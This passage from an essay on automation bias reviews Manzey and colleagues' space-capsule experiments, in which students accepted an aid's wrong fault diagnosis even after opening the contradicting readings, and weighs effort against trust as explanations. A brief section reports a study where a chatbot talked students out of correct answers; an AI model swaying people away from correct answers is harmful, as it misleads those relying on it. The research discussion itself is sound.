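Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people an aid whose answers they could check, and recorded what they looked at before accepting an answer. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and a clock started, and the student had to identify which of nine faults it was and send the matching repair order.

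A control group of 14 did this without an aid throughout. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault. For a third of them, it did only that. For another third, it also listed what to do, and for the rest, it carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

The evidence stayed hidden until the student clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings would settle each diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis took two to four clicks, and for the most complicated faults the student also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. A check was complete if the student did everything necessary between the alarm and the first repair order. The researchers could therefore tell from the log who had looked at the evidence, which they couldn't have done with Skitka's flight simulator.

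The students had a training session of several hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. During the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then one wrong one.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the aid probably caused about 15 of the 18 errors. Seven of the 18 hadn't finished checking, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed.

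On average, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who caught the error. But students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while students who missed it spent the same time as usual.

On the earlier faults, both groups had spent about the same time on each reading, so the second group was not necessarily careless. The extra time could also be a result of catching the error, because people naturally look longer at a reading once they notice it doesn't fit.

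#### What the students had taken in

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what students had noticed. All 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings compared.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
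| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who got a wrong diagnosis from the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Followed it after an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after a complete check | 11 | 5 |
| Complete check, but couldn't recall the readings correctly | not asked | 4 |
| Complete check, and could recall them | not asked | 1 |

The researchers therefore distinguish three effects. Some people check only part of the evidence, some knowingly discount the evidence against the advice, and others look at that evidence without taking it in, as some of the medical students who obeyed false warnings may have done. Only one student clearly discounted the evidence, and he couldn't give a clear reason for his decision.

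Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. It was actually much lower. The fourth couldn't say how two readings compared, although he had opened both. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their memory.

Manzey's team attributed these errors to inattention, arguing that the students kept checking but had stopped concentrating on what they saw. This is plausible, but the three students who reported a standard flow may instead have let the diagnosis influence how they read the meter, a bias that can affect even careful readers. Or they may have read it correctly and remembered it wrongly, like the pilots who recalled warning signs that had not been there. Questions asked after the decision can't distinguish between these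 explanations, and the analysis is based on only five people.

Of the 29 students who erred in the two experiments, 16 had opened the readings, but only one had certainly taken them in. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people check wrong advice and still accept it if checking only means opening the readings.

#### How much the checks cost

The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, and the oxygen level could drift out of range while they worked on a fault. So the experiment doesn't show what people do without load or hurry.

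Some of the results support the effort explanation. Students did 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the most complex. They opened fewer useful but nonessential readings as the session went on. Students whose aid carried out the repair tended to skip the interventions needed to confirm the most complicated faults, and they settled on a repair order in about 21 seconds, against about 28 for the other aided groups.

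But the students who saved this effort did not make more errors. In the group that skipped the most checks, 36% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 43% and 50% in the other two groups. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the one wrong diagnosis may not have been the kind they skipped checking.

Careful checking also probably took much more time than it saved. A wrong repair order delayed the student by at least a minute, because a repair took 60 seconds and the student then had to send another. If a student thought the aid had a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect check would save about three seconds on average, or slightly more counting the time needed to find the real fault. Students nevertheless opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, presumably because the researchers had told them to check.

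This suggests the best defence of the effort explanation here. A student who checks only because of an instruction can satisfy it by clicking on the readings and save effort by not thinking about them. Comparing a reading with what it should be takes more concentration than opening it, and the log doesn't record whether the student made the comparison.

### Single tasks and short checks

Studies of simple monitoring give the argument little support, since people with nothing else to do seem to manage an easy check. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who had only one automated gauge system to watch caught its failures very efficiently. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a similar result by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), who found no difference between aided and unaided people in detecting failures during a single task.

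Medical diagnosis looks more promising, because automation bias appears there even in single tasks, as Lyell and Coiera found for detecting cancer and interpreting heart traces. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite Dratsch and others (2023), who found that wrong recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms, at every level of experience. But to check a recommendation, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, which is the full task. These studies therefore show that people can accept wrong advice without being overloaded, but not that they accept it when checking is easy.

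The medical students in the prescribing experiment are a better case. They had no deadline, and those who missed dangerous medicines reported less load than those who caught them. Some followed a false warning even after opening the entry that contradicted it. However, looking up a medicine still takes some reading.

In some recent experiments with language models, the advice takes much less time to check. Shaw and Nave gave participants short puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Even without a time limit, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about 21 percentage points more often than people working alone answered incorrectly. In the film-question experiments, people gave the AI's wrong answers even though declining to answer would also have taken no effort.

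In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot often talked students out of correct answers they had been almost certain of. The students had already worked out their answers and could have kept them with no further effort. Arguing with a fluent chatbot may be tiring, but most of these conversations were short.

By contrast, nobody accepted a wrong route through the maze when a blue line marked the error. A person who reads "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can check the sum in seconds but has to think of doing so. The maze and the puzzle therefore differ both in how much effort a check takes and in whether anything prompts it.

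#### What predicts acceptance when checking is easy

If saving effort isn't why people accept wrong advice when checking is easy, something else should predict who accepts it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe such a pattern in the work of Skitka's team. When people had to watch for contrary information, believing that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to commission errors. In earlier work, where all the information was easy to reach, the same belief strongly predicted whether people followed the computer when that information contradicted it.

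This fits Skitka's engine scenario, in which one cluster of participants leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. Effort can't explain that split, because neither choice involved more looking than the other, but differences in how much people trust computers could.

If the pattern is general, effort mainly affects whether people look, and trust mainly affects how they act on what they see. The evidence is thin, because the two findings come from different tasks and the relation between belief and compliance is a correlation. People who trust computers more may also have good reasons to.

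### Replies that experiments can test

Defenders of the effort explanation have several replies to cases like these. Some make predictions of their own.

Thinking can be unpleasant even when people have capacity to spare. In support of this, people in the card-deck experiments who had an hour to fill still preferred the easier deck. A task without load can therefore still take effort that people want to avoid. An experimenter could test this explanation by measuring how much each person would pay to avoid checking a particular gauge, and then seeing whether those who would pay most accept the most wrong advice about it. A bonus larger than that amount should also make people check, if they can read the gauge.

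Monitoring a machine can tire people even when they have little to do. Dzindolet and colleagues list fatigue and boredom among the drawbacks of doing a task, so someone who watches a reliable machine all afternoon may find even a quick check burdensome. If so, acceptance of wrong advice should rise over a session.

In the second life-support experiment, students who had never seen the aid fail did not follow wrong diagnoses more often after longer use. Six of 22 followed one after half an hour and five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did so after two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. In the first experiment, students kept up the necessary checks across three 40-minute blocks. Manzey and colleagues think their task is motivating for people who have learned it, so these results may not apply to a dull night shift in a real control room.

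**People without a deadline may still want to finish soon.** Someone working online for a fixed fee earns more per hour by answering quickly, and a student may want to go home. This could explain much of the acceptance of wrong advice in untimed experiments, including those with chatbots. If so, acceptance should fall when everyone has to stay for the same length of time. The blocks in the life-support experiments had a fixed length, so skipping a check did not let anyone leave sooner, yet 43% of the aided students in the first experiment still followed the wrong diagnosis. They may have felt some hurry to stop the alarm and its clock.

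**Accepting saves the work of disagreeing.** People who reviewed emission figures accepted more wrong ones when they had to supply the correction themselves. In the capsule, students who rejected the diagnosis had to find the right one. Students whose aid normally carried out the repair also lost that help, while those whose aid only named the fault had to do the repair themselves either way. If saving work explained the acceptance, students whose aid normally did the repair should have accepted the wrong diagnosis more often. They accepted it slightly less often (36% against 43%), though the groups were small.

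People skip checks because the aid is nearly always right, so one early failure should make them more careful. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail at the start later followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Students who had seen a failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%).

This supports the effort explanation, because checking is more worthwhile when errors seem more likely, but it fits the authority hypothesis equally well, because the failure also reduced trust. Neither explains why the students kept checking almost perfectly after about 20 correct diagnoses, when their trust had mostly recovered. They may have formed a habit.

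The same reasoning predicts that a run of successes will make people less careful, as Manzey's team also expected. Trust did rise over the first three blocks among students who hadn't seen a failure, but students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five.

### Replies that fit any result

Other defenses of the effort explanation can't be proved wrong, because their only evidence that effort played a part is the error itself. If a student reads the nitrogen flow correctly, knows that it contradicts the diagnosis and still follows the diagnosis, a defender can say that weighing the two was too much work. If the student can't recall the reading, the defender can say that he saved attention. If he accepts the diagnosis after a long look, the defender can say that he found it tiring to trust himself. Each of these may be true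 of a particular student, but together they cover every way a student could accept the wrong diagnosis.

Researchers could test the claim about attention by measuring attention before anyone makes a mistake. They could occasionally pause the simulation while the aid is working correctly and ask students what they have just read. If the claim is right, students who often can't say should be more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. In the first experiment, the time students spent on each reading did not predict who would do so, but time is a cruder measure than recall.

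Defenders could also say in advance how little effort they would count as almost none. Suppose an aid is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors and never spoils a right answer, and each mistake costs 50 cents. A check is then worth 8 cents on average. Suppose also that people who know these figures would do the check for a payment of 1 cent. If they still skip it and accept the aid's errors, the effort of checking can't be what stops them. If they make the check, read the evidence correctly and accept the wrong answer anyway, the effort of checking can't be the reason either, because they have already made that effort.
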